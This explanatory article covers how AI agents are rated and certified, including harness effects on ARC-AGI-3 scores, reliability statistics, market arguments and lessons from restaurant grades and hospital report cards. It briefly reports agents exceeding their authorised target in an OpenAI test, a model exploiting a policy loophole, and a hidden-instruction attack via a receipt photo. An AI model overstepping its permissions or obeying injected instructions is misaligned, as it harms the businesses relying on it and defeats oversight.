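# Rating and certifying deployed AI agents from evaluation results

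## What does a rating or certificate of an AI agent claim?

Ratings and certificates of AI agents are published statements about how well, dependably or safely an agent does work on someone's behalf. An agent is an AI model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it carry out tasks. It can look up records, send messages and spend money, while a plain chatbot only answers. Thousands of agents are already on offer, according to *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)*, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's plan for a public rating service. Few buyers can try more than a handful, so they rely on a score, a row of stars, a place in a ranking or a badge. Each of these summarizes a test in which somebody tried one version of the agent on some set of tasks, under some conditions, and judged the results by some rule. Disputes over a rating are often about one of those details.

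Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent checks who the customer is, finds the order, reads the shop's policy, refunds the money and closes the ticket. The model supplies the language and reasoning. The harness is the software around the model that passes on the customer's message, provides the tools and manages how much of a long exchange the model can still see. The shop sets the permissions, such as whether the agent may refund $100 or $1,000 without asking anyone.

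An evaluation tests an agent by giving it an input and applying a grading rule to its output, which is roughly the definition in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A rating is a published score, grade or rank that compares agents, such as 87% on refund tasks or third out of forty. A certificate is a statement by a named body, the certifier, that a defined agent met stated requirements at a stated time, and every agent that meets those requirements can hold the same certificate.

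An audit is the work that may lead to a certificate. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils requirements set beforehand. The auditor of the refund agent might read its logs, find out who can change the payout limit and rerun a sample of tests. Accreditation is a higher body's recognition that the certifier is competent and impartial. That body checks the certifier's work, not the shop's agent.

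A certifier's official status can determine whether its work leads to a formal certificate. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) opened a scheme for high-risk biometric AI while it was still seeking designation as a Notified Body, which it needs to certify such systems under the EU's AI Act, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Until BSI is designated, clients get help preparing for certification but no formal certificate.

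A certificate can also cover something other than the agent. *RAI Certification*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists systems, components, development processes, developers, operators and whole organisations as possible subjects of certification. When a shop sees "certified" on the website of a refund agent's maker, the certifier may have examined how the company manages its AI work without ever running the agent. Some schemes do cover agents themselves, including AIUC-1, a standard written for AI agents.

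### From test to published rating

An evaluator first records exactly what is being tested. For the refund agent, the record lists the model and its version, the harness, the standing instructions, the tools, the permissions and the edition of the refund policy. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on puzzles and games, keeps a configuration file for each model with its name, its reasoning level (how much it reasons before answering) and its limits on text. Security assessors also tie their findings to a specific version. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes a November 2026 case in which the firm NCC Group evaluated 72 security claims for version 26.2 of a product that controls what agents may do. A buyer who installs a later version has to check what changed.

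Much of a rating's meaning also depends on the tasks in the test. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and a balance of cases where the agent should act and cases where it should hold back. That balance matters a good deal for refunds, because an agent that pays every claim would get full marks on a test made up only of honest claims. Tasks can also contain mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

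An agent's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next even on identical input, so many testers repeat each task. Rabanser and colleagues repeated each task five times, while ARC Prize uses a single run.

An illustrative refund test from Anthropic grades the agent in several ways. A program checks the shop's final records to see whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, because an agent can write that the money is on its way when no payment exists. Another check uses the log to determine whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. An AI judge (a language model that grades the agent's work) then assesses whether the reply showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and was based on the shop's actual policy.

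To combine these grades, the tester can require a pass on every check, set a threshold for a weighted sum of the scores, or mix the two. A warm tone can make up for a skipped identity check if the tester uses a weighted sum with a low enough threshold, but not if the agent must pass every check.

The more careful testers also have rules for publishing results. ARC Prize commits to publishing within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the end of the test if the model is already out. It allows its "Verified" badge only beside scores that it has verified. It lists most outside submissions on a separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where scores are self-reported unless marked otherwise.

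ISO/IEC has terms for what can happen to a certificate after it is issued. Surveillance means repeating the checks so that the certificate's statement stays valid, suspension means restricting that statement temporarily, and withdrawal means revoking it. Benchmark scores usually have no such procedures. ARC Prize can remove a result and bar the party responsible if it finds that someone manipulated the test, but an honest score stays true of the configuration that earned it, even though the agent on sale may have changed since.

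### Why the rating belongs to the whole agent

Anthropic's guide states that an evaluation of an agent measures the harness and the model working together, although a reader who sees that a model scored 90% will naturally credit the model. A case from September 2026 shows how much the score can depend on the harness.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results for the same model on two harnesses on the same day. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's own maker designed: it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories so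 that earlier work remains usable. The best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has the full set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

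The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but that hardly matters, since at "high" the gap is 45 points and at "max" it is 36. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra on the Provider Adapter still beat its own best score on the Standard harness by 34 points. The better result was cheaper too, at about $19,000 against $26,000. (Both sums exceed the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy gives as its limit for a run, so a published procedure is worth comparing with what the tester did.)

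OpenAI had argued for its own settings weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the official harness discarded the older GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and histories compacted, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself, so we no longer have only OpenAI's word for the size of the effect.

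Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with the features built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread at launch set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

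Even the right comparison is not enough for the shop, because its refund agent runs on a harness that ARC Prize never tested, with the shop's own policy text, tools and payout limit. For this reason, one of BSI's new schemes assesses the finished application, so the client's data, instructions and guardrails all affect the result. That is closer to what a buyer needs, but it makes suppliers harder to compare.

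### Five claims that do not imply one another

"This agent is good at refunds" could mean that it can process a refund (capability), that it does so every time (reliability), that it resists people trying to cheat it (security), that it does only what the shop has allowed (conduct within permissions), or that customers like dealing with it (user satisfaction).

An agent can be highly capable but unreliable. Suppose it succeeds in 75% of attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. A programmer who can discard bad drafts may care only about the 98%. A shop whose agent gets one attempt with each of three customers needs every attempt to succeed, so the 42% is the relevant figure.

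Average success also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. An agent that always passes eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two has an accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 1. An agent that passes every task in four runs out of five also has an accuracy of 80%, but its consistency is 0.6², or 0.36. The shop can have a human handle the two kinds of request that the first agent always fails, but it can't tell in advance which requests the second agent will fail.

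Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on customer service and hardly any on GAIA, a test of general assistant work. They used two benchmarks and one harness for each, so other agents might do better or worse. The direction of the finding seems plausible. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in the customer-service test, which is relevant to any shop.

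They also kept harm out of their overall reliability score, because averaging can give frequent minor breaches and rare grave ones the same score. Their safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where severity runs from 0.25 for a minor breach to 1 for a grave one. An agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of tasks and an agent that commits a grave breach in 1% of tasks both score 0.99, though few shops would consider them equally safe.

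Security needs separate tests because ordinary tests sample ordinary use and can miss the weaknesses that attackers look for. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, so a refund agent could do very well by their measures and still pay out to a customer who hides instructions to the agent in a photographed receipt. *AIRQ* (2026), from the security vendor Adversa AI, ranks more than 100 agents on security.

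An agent can also overstep without being attacked, and skill may help it do so. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated flight booking. The model failed the test as written, though Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer, and an airline might object to it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab wants ratings to address whose interests an agent serves. Its planned service, part of a collaboration with the Consumer Reports Innovation Lab, would cover legal duties such as care and loyalty as well as performance.

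Customer satisfaction can be high even when an agent does its job badly. For example, a refund agent that pays every claim will please customers until the shop runs out of money. There is also some evidence that popularity follows test scores only loosely. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 50 agents and found a rank correlation of 0.05 between benchmark performance and adoption, and of 0.27 between benchmark performance and the tone of online discussion (1 would mean identical orderings, 0 no relation). These numbers call for caution because agents with no published benchmark score got a filler value of 0.5, which probably weakens any correlation, and because people who post about software are not typical users.

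### Who does the judging

The ISO/IEC standard classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. The first party is the provider, even when it hires an outside consultant whom it controls. A second party has a user's interest. This group covers buyers, potential buyers, and bodies that represent them, and the standard's examples of such bodies include consumer organisations and regulators. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. As the standard defines certification, it always comes from a third party.

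The judge of an AI agent may be its maker, its customers, an independent expert body or the public. OpenAI reports from its own test of models facing difficult or impossible tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Customers give stars to coding agents on the marketplace for the code editor VS Code. BSI, an independent expert body, tests a company's chatbot for correct answers and factual consistency. Members of the public judge agents on sites such as Agent Arena, which uses their judgements to rank the agents.

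ISO/IEC's scheme has no separate category for the public. A group drawn from the public may include customers, casual visitors, competitors and the maker's own staff, so its independence depends on who takes part. Customer reviews are of uncertain independence for the same reason wherever anyone can post them, including under ERC-8004, a draft standard for publishing feedback about agents on the Ethereum blockchain.

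One rating can also draw on several of these sources. AgentPulse gives benchmark results a weight of 35%, adoption 25%, the tone of public discussion 20% and the health of the project behind the agent 20%, with customers' star ratings as a small part of that last share. Among the 11 agents with published scores on a coding benchmark, OpenAI's Codex came second on the benchmark and fourth on the combined measure. It had no public code repository, package or marketplace listing from which to count users, so its adoption score was zero. Gao and colleagues say the drop reflects what they could observe, not the agent's quality.

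## What are the arguments for and against rating agents in public?

A shop or an agent's maker can test a refund agent and keep the results private. Publishing a rating changes what other people do. Buyers may switch to the agents that did well, and makers may start designing agents for the test. There is little direct evidence yet on which effect is larger for agents. The best evidence comes from one experiment and from ratings in other trades.

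### The case for publishing

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how a market can shrink or vanish when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Its example was used cars, but the reasoning also applies to refund agents. Suppose half the agents on sale are reliable and half are not. A reliable agent saves a shop $1,000 a month and costs its maker $800 a month to run. An unreliable one saves the shop $400 and costs $200. Shops can't tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average saving, $700. The maker of the reliable agent would lose at least $100 a month on each sale, so it leaves the market. Once shops realize that only unreliable agents remain, the price falls to $400 or less. If shops trusted a test that identified reliable agents, those agents could sell for between $800 and $1,000 a month.

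In Akerlof's example, no cars are sold even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2 and is worth ¾*p* to a buyer, so buyers won't pay *p*.

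The collapse depends on the particular costs and prices. If the reliable agent cost $600 a month to run, its maker could stay in business at a price of $700. But it would earn only $100 on each sale while the maker of the unreliable agent earned $500, so makers would have little financial reason to invest in reliability.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that agents hiring other agents are already in this position. The common protocols let an agent advertise a skill but have no field for how often it gets the job right. Errors also compound along a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time. Mittal's remedy is to make overclaiming unprofitable, through tests that weak agents struggle to pass and a reputation that outlasts one sale. The paper offers a model but no new measurements, so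 it doesn't show that good makers are leaving.

One experiment suggests that public scores help buyers choose better systems. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people make decisions over ten rounds, on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, participants could decide alone or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system, while others saw nothing about quality. The score alone helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. It steered people to better systems, though less successfully when most of the systems were bad. It didn't make them delegate more often. The market was simulated and the scores were truthful, so the experiment can't show what happens when makers try to raise their scores.

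Public ratings are one remedy for hidden quality. Akerlof lists others: guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. The maker of a refund agent could promise to repay every wrong refund, and many shops might prefer that to a grade. But a small maker's promise is worth little if a weekend of wrong refunds could bankrupt it, and a new maker has no brand to lose.

Sharing tests also saves money. Suppose a thorough test costs $20,000 and 500 shops are considering the same agent. If each shop runs its own test, they spend $10 million in total. If one body tests the agent and each shop spends $1,000 checking it against the shop's own policy, the total is $520,000. Mittal makes a similar case for independent evaluators and adds that a buyer who distrusts them can still run its own tests.

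A public result can also reward improvement. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 proposal for shared systems around agents, predicts "races to the top" if people can choose to deal only with agents certified for good conduct. Public results would also help insurers and courts, which both need a standard for comparison. An insurer has to price the risk of wrong refunds, and a court may have to decide whether a shop was careless in choosing its agent.

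NTIA's *Market Development* (2024) made many of these arguments for AI systems in general. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, pointed to the ENERGY STAR label for efficient appliances and to LEED, which grades green buildings at four levels. It suggested that certification could protect a company from some legal liability if lawmakers allowed it. It also conceded that AI certifiers would find it hard to gain legitimacy and credibility. The appliance comparison is slightly too favorable to AI ratings, because a good refund decision depends on the shop's policy, while a kilowatt-hour is the same everywhere.

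The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to launch a rating service for AI agents. It intends to bring companies together to set industry standards, and to build an AI judge that checks for risky conduct in simulated and real settings. It also wants to secure the ratings cryptographically. This would help buyers confirm that nobody had altered a rating, but a rating based on a poor test would still be unreliable.

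### Objections and replies

A badge can lead buyers to trust an agent with more than anyone tested. A shop might see "certified" and raise the payout limit from $100 to $1,000, although the tester never tried a claim above $100. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* recommends that a certificate claim only what current science can establish about the agent, which would help if buyers read the claim. An argument for badges is that, without them, most small shops would rely on the maker's advertising, which has no stated limits. People can also trust too little. In a study by Erlei and colleagues, participants with full information delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything.

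*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt certification. It defines a certification method as a procedure that lists agents and never lists one that is unsafe on a given input. For any such procedure, the paper constructs an agent that makes the same request in every context and is safe on every input, yet never appears on the list. A certifier who never wrongly approves an agent must therefore miss some safe ones. This is less damaging than the title suggests, because a shop needs only one safe agent. Most certificates rest on samples of tests, so they can also approve unsafe agents, which is the more dangerous error.

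Makers will also work on whatever the rater measures. Phillip Leslie, an economist who studied restaurant grades, expected that if health insurers were graded, they might change their behaviour to get the best grade even where the criteria were not ideal (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). He also noted that some patients want the cheapest plan and others the best care, so one grade can't serve both. The reply is that working to the test is what a rater wants if the test measures what buyers need. A refund test that includes dishonest claims and checks the shop's payment records gives a maker fewer easy ways to score well than one that asks customers whether they felt listened to. Keeping the tasks secret and replacing them regularly also helps.

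Results from one setting may not hold in another, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on two harnesses showed. Different testers can also mean different things by a pass. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that certificates from different auditors can't be compared without a standard definition of the benchmark. Raters can respond by making narrower claims. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would certify agents task by task, so an agent approved to compare products would need separate approval to pay for them. A narrow claim holds up better in new settings, but a shop may then need several certificates for one agent.

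Testing costs weigh most heavily on small makers. A $26,000 test, roughly what ARC Prize spent on one Astra run, costs 52 cents per customer for a maker with 50,000 customers and $520 per customer for a maker with 50. Akerlof warned that private institutions that vouch for quality can concentrate power, and a rating that only large firms can afford would do that. But without a rating, an unknown maker has to compete against well-known brands, and building such a brand costs far more than $26,000. A public body could also pay for testing. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grades, which raised its food safety budget by about 19%.

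The last objection is adverse selection. Makers with poor products have the most reason to seek an easy badge, since makers with a good name gain little from one. Whether the badge helps buyers depends on which agents get it. Suppose 80% of agents are sound. If 50% of the sound agents and 5% of the unsound ones earn the badge, an agent with the badge has about a 98% chance of being sound. If 20% of the sound agents and 40% of the unsound ones have it, the chance drops to 67%, which is worse than the 80% chance a buyer would get by picking an agent at random. Two good replies are that the certifier can check applicants properly, and that a rater can test every important agent whether or not its maker applies.

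### What happened in restaurants, hospitals and on the web

Los Angeles County is a good test of publication itself, because the county was already inspecting restaurants before it started publishing the results. In November 1997 a television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in the window. Jin and Leslie's 2003 study, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B, and the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Inspectors could have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which fell by 20% relative to the rest of California.

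The famous illness finding has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data to 1983–2009. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before grading began, so illness was already falling from a peak. The original method also found the same "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have influenced restaurants there.

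That is possible, but the outbreak seems the simpler explanation. The grades may still have improved health. Ho and colleagues say that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even sizeable effects. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which are still evidence that restaurants and diners respond to public grades.

This makes it plausible that public grades for agents would shift sales and push scores up. It also shows why a rater should not treat rising scores as proof of better service. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003. A rater who saw the same rise among refund agents would still have to check whether shops were losing less money to wrong refunds. Inspectors made about 75,000 restaurant visits in 2003 because each kitchen needs its own, whereas one test of a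 standard agent can serve every shop that runs it unchanged. Once shops add their own tools and rules, their agents are more likely to need separate tests.

Hospitals had a worse experience with public ratings. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. It added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, the year Pennsylvania started its own report cards. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons knew more about their patients than the statisticians did. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in these two states with trends elsewhere. They studied both bypass patients, whom surgeons can choose, and elderly heart attack patients, whom hospitals mostly have to admit.

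After the report cards, surgeons operated on healthier people. In the year before treatment, bypass patients' hospital spending was about 4 to 5% lower than the trend elsewhere would predict, and their days in hospital were lower by a similar margin. Heart attack patients showed no such change. A heart attack patient's chance of a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of 13.1%, with the whole increase among the less ill. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points from a base of 5.5%.

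Teaching hospitals did take on more of the difficult heart attack cases, which suggests that patients were finding more suitable hospitals. But hospital spending rose, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Earlier studies in New York had found dramatic improvements in care, but they looked only at people who had surgery. A surgeon who turns away the riskiest patients will have a lower death rate without operating any better.

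The same thing could happen with a refund agent if its rating came from live use. Suppose 1,000 customers write in, 800 with simple requests and 200 with difficult ones. The agent correctly handles 95% of the simple requests and 50% of the difficult ones, for 860 successes, or 86%. Its maker then sets it to pass every difficult request to a human. The agent now succeeds with 760 of the 800 customers it serves, so its published rate rises to 95% even though it has not improved at anything. If the rater instead counts everyone who wrote in, the agent resolved 76% of cases without help, and the rater can report the handovers separately.

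A fixed set of test tasks mostly prevents an agent's maker from selecting cases to improve its score, because the tester chooses the cases. The maker can still choose which tests to enter and which results to advertise. It may be hard to get the benefits of publishing ratings without tempting makers to be selective. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reads two studies as showing that public report cards both improve quality and change which patients get treated, while private ones do neither.

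Web trust seals are the clearest case of adverse selection. In the 2000s, a website could display a privacy seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he served. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also tested the programs it found for spyware by installing them on a separate virtual computer.

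Of the 924 sites in this sample with a TRUSTe seal, 50 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measures, or 5.4%. Among sites without the seal, the figure was 2.5%. Put the other way round, about 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had the seal, against 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, so the seal should have made a visitor more suspicious. The problem also grew over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the early figures are rough.)

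TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both statements are true, the seal could still attract worse sites than average. A better defence is that TRUSTe's rules and SiteAdvisor's tests covered different things. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's privacy rules. But visitors seem to have read the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and critics of agent badges worry about the same kind of false assurance.

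BBBOnLine checked its applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, though the numbers are too small to show that its members were better than average. The extra checking also created a backlog of applications. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates in total and later closed the privacy scheme to new applicants. A voluntary agent badge that relies mainly on makers' own statements would run much the same risk as TRUSTe's seal, while a stricter one may struggle to keep up with thousands of agents. TRUSTe may have been lenient partly because its customers were paying it.

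### Grade, pass mark, report or no publication

The choice of format affects which of these problems a rating will have. For the refund agent, the options might look like this:

| Form | Example | Strongest for |
|---|---|---|
| Public grade | "B for standard retail refunds" | Widely sold agents that do the same common job for many buyers |
| Pass mark | "Met the payout-limit and identity-check requirements" | Agents that can spend money or cause other lasting harm |
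| Report without a grade | Version, test conditions, results by type of request, known failures | Specialist agents and agents that each buyer heavily customizes |
| No publication | Results stay with the shop or the maker | In-house agents, prototypes, and agents whose work users can check cheaply |

A public grade suits buyers who want roughly the same thing and have little time. Diners want clean kitchens, and most small shops want an agent that pays honest claims, refuses dishonest ones and stays within its limit. A grade also gives makers a reason to improve agents that are already good enough to sell. The rater should include all the leading agents and publish the bad grades too, or the grades will have the same self-selection problem as the web seals.

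How the rater presents a low result also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. Adding a plain warning for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intention by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to get a second warning. For agents, a clear warning on the few worst may be more useful than a finer scale for the rest, especially since small score differences can easily be due to chance.

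A pass mark works well for requirements that good results elsewhere can't offset, such as the identity check, but only if each of those requirements has its own. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that approves an agent if it passes at least 95% of simulated tests, sends it to a human reviewer between 80% and 95%, and rejects it below 80%. That pass rate counts a clumsy email and a $1,000 payment to a stranger equally, so a certifier would need separate limits for serious failures.

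*Delegation Rights* adds that certification should check whether an agent stays within its authorized limits and leaves a record that someone can review. The drawback of any pass mark is that a maker gets no public credit for exceeding it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates for how independently an agent acts, each supported by a written case. For instance, the maker might argue that its agent is safe in certain high-stakes settings because it consults the user before acting. The written case helps buyers who need to know why an agent was certified.

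A report without a grade leaves the buyer to judge the agent. Mittal imagines an agent that publishes its reliability as about 0.91 on a named benchmark, along with the size and date of the test, the document length at which accuracy begins to fall, the version tested and an expiry date 30 days away. A hospital or a large retailer could compare those conditions with its own, but a small shop probably won't. A maker that writes its own report can also make unfavourable details hard to find. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* suggests combining formats by giving agents both a pass-or-fail certificate and a continuous score.

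Sometimes there is no good reason to publish a rating. If a company builds an agent for its own accounts department, outsiders can't buy it, so a public grade wouldn't help anyone choose. The 95% gate for enterprise agents works without a public announcement. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of a software engineering agent whose reliability is unknown but whose code a user can check by running other software. Checking each piece of work may then be more useful than knowing the agent's average reliability. A shop could do the same with refunds by having a person approve each one, but it would lose much of the saving it bought the agent for.

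## How do test results become a grade or a pass?

After running the refund agent 300 times, a tester has to turn the 300 pass-or-fail results into a grade or a certification decision. This takes statistics, because a good result can be luck. The tester also has to choose the rules for grading, and two reasonable rules can rank different agents first.

### How many runs a claim needs

Testers usually start from the binomial model, which assumes that the agent fails each run with the same probability *q* and that no run affects another. Under this model, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

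Suppose the maker wants to claim that its agent fails less than 1% of the time. A tester who requires 299 runs without a failure will wrongly accept an agent that really fails 1% of the time in slightly fewer than 5% of tests. With 298 runs, the figure would be slightly more than 5%. Here, "95% confidence" means keeping this error rate below 5%. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent is good, which would also depend on how many bad agents come in for testing.

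The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the failure rate after any number of clean runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. That is 13.9% after 20 clean runs, 5.8% after 50 and about 0.33% after 900. An agent that passed 900 runs without a mistake could still get 33 of a shop's 10,000 monthly refunds wrong.

A single failure makes the claim much harder to support. The tester needs 473 runs to claim a failure rate below 1% with one failure, and 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), which calculates similar numbers for software trained by trial and error, notes that the number of runs needed grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. It suggests adding runs only while certification still looks feasible. That saves money, but the tester has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because someone who keeps adding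 runs until the result clears the limit will approve too many agents.

Neither assumption of the binomial model is safe for agents. Test tasks are rarely a random sample of customers' requests. Suppose an agent mishandles 0.5% of ordinary claims and 10% of claims that come with a photographed receipt. If 2% of the test tasks include a photograph, the agent fails about 0.7% of the tasks. At a shop where 30% of claims include one, it mishandles about 3.4% of claims. Repeating the same test would only make the 0.7% estimate more precise.

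Runs also tend to fail together. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. A badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names, and the agent missed two matches on a UN sanctions list. The same fault could affect many other names, so the two failures were not independent.

Repeated tasks raise a similar problem. If 300 clean runs consist of 30 tasks tried ten times each, and the agent always gets the same result on the same task, the tester has only 30 independent results. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 9.5% instead of 1%. For most agents, the limit probably falls between the two. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for agents, warns against treating them as unconditional safety claims, because audits don't test the assumptions behind the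 certificates.

### Passing and failing by luck

Many testers set pass marks without allowing for this uncertainty. A tester might run 100 tasks and approve any agent that completes at least 95. An agent whose true success rate is 93% should fail, but it will pass about 29% of the time. If its maker gets three tries and needs only one pass, the chance rises to 1 − 0.71³, or about 64%. A maker that runs the test in private and publishes only its best attempt gets the same advantage.

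Good agents can also fail by chance. An agent that succeeds exactly 95% of the time will fail this test about 38% of the time, so a ban on retakes would be harsh. A better rule is to combine the results of all attempts. If the tester requires 285 successes over three attempts of 100 tasks each, the 93% agent passes only about 10% of the time. A maker that has improved its agent between attempts could reasonably ask to restart the count, preferably with new tasks.

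Another option is to require that the agent clear the bar even after allowing for chance. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, bases its pass verdict on the lower end of a confidence interval. With a one-sided 95% limit and a bar of 95%, an agent would need at least 99 passes in 100 runs. The 93% agent would pass less than 1% of the time, but an agent that succeeds 97% of the time would pass only about 19% of the time. A bigger test is the better remedy. With 1,000 runs and a bar of 950 passes, with no allowance for chance, the 93% agent almost always fails and the 97% agent almost always passes.

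### Succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of completing eight independent runs in a row. If a shop uses it to process eight refund requests, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 57%.

That figure applies to eight requests drawn at random. If the agent fails the same tenth of the tasks every time, and the tester repeats each task eight times, it passes all eight attempts on 90% of the tasks. A published reliability figure is hard to interpret unless the rater says whether it measures success across randomly drawn requests or across repeated attempts at the same task.

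*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), an open specification for recording agent evaluations, estimates the chance of *k* passes in a row as the share of all possible groups of *k* recorded runs that contain no failure. If the agent passed *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs from *n*. After nine passes in ten runs, for example, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight contain no failure, so the estimated chance of eight passes in a row is 20%.

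The formula is correct on average, although this result looks too low beside the 43%. About 35% of the time, an agent with a true success rate of 90% passes all ten runs and gets an estimate of 100%. A buyer can learn very little from one task, so the tester has to average over many. Bousetouane's specification prohibits publishing such a rate for fewer than five tasks.

### Four ways to combine results

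The simplest rule is a pass threshold. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance* uses 95% for approval and 80% for human review. A high pass rate is much less reassuring if the test scenarios skip important rules. In the paper's pilot, the best method of generating scenarios covered only 48.3% of 125 legal requirements, although the scheme calls for 95% coverage. An agent could therefore pass every scenario without being tested on about half of the requirements.

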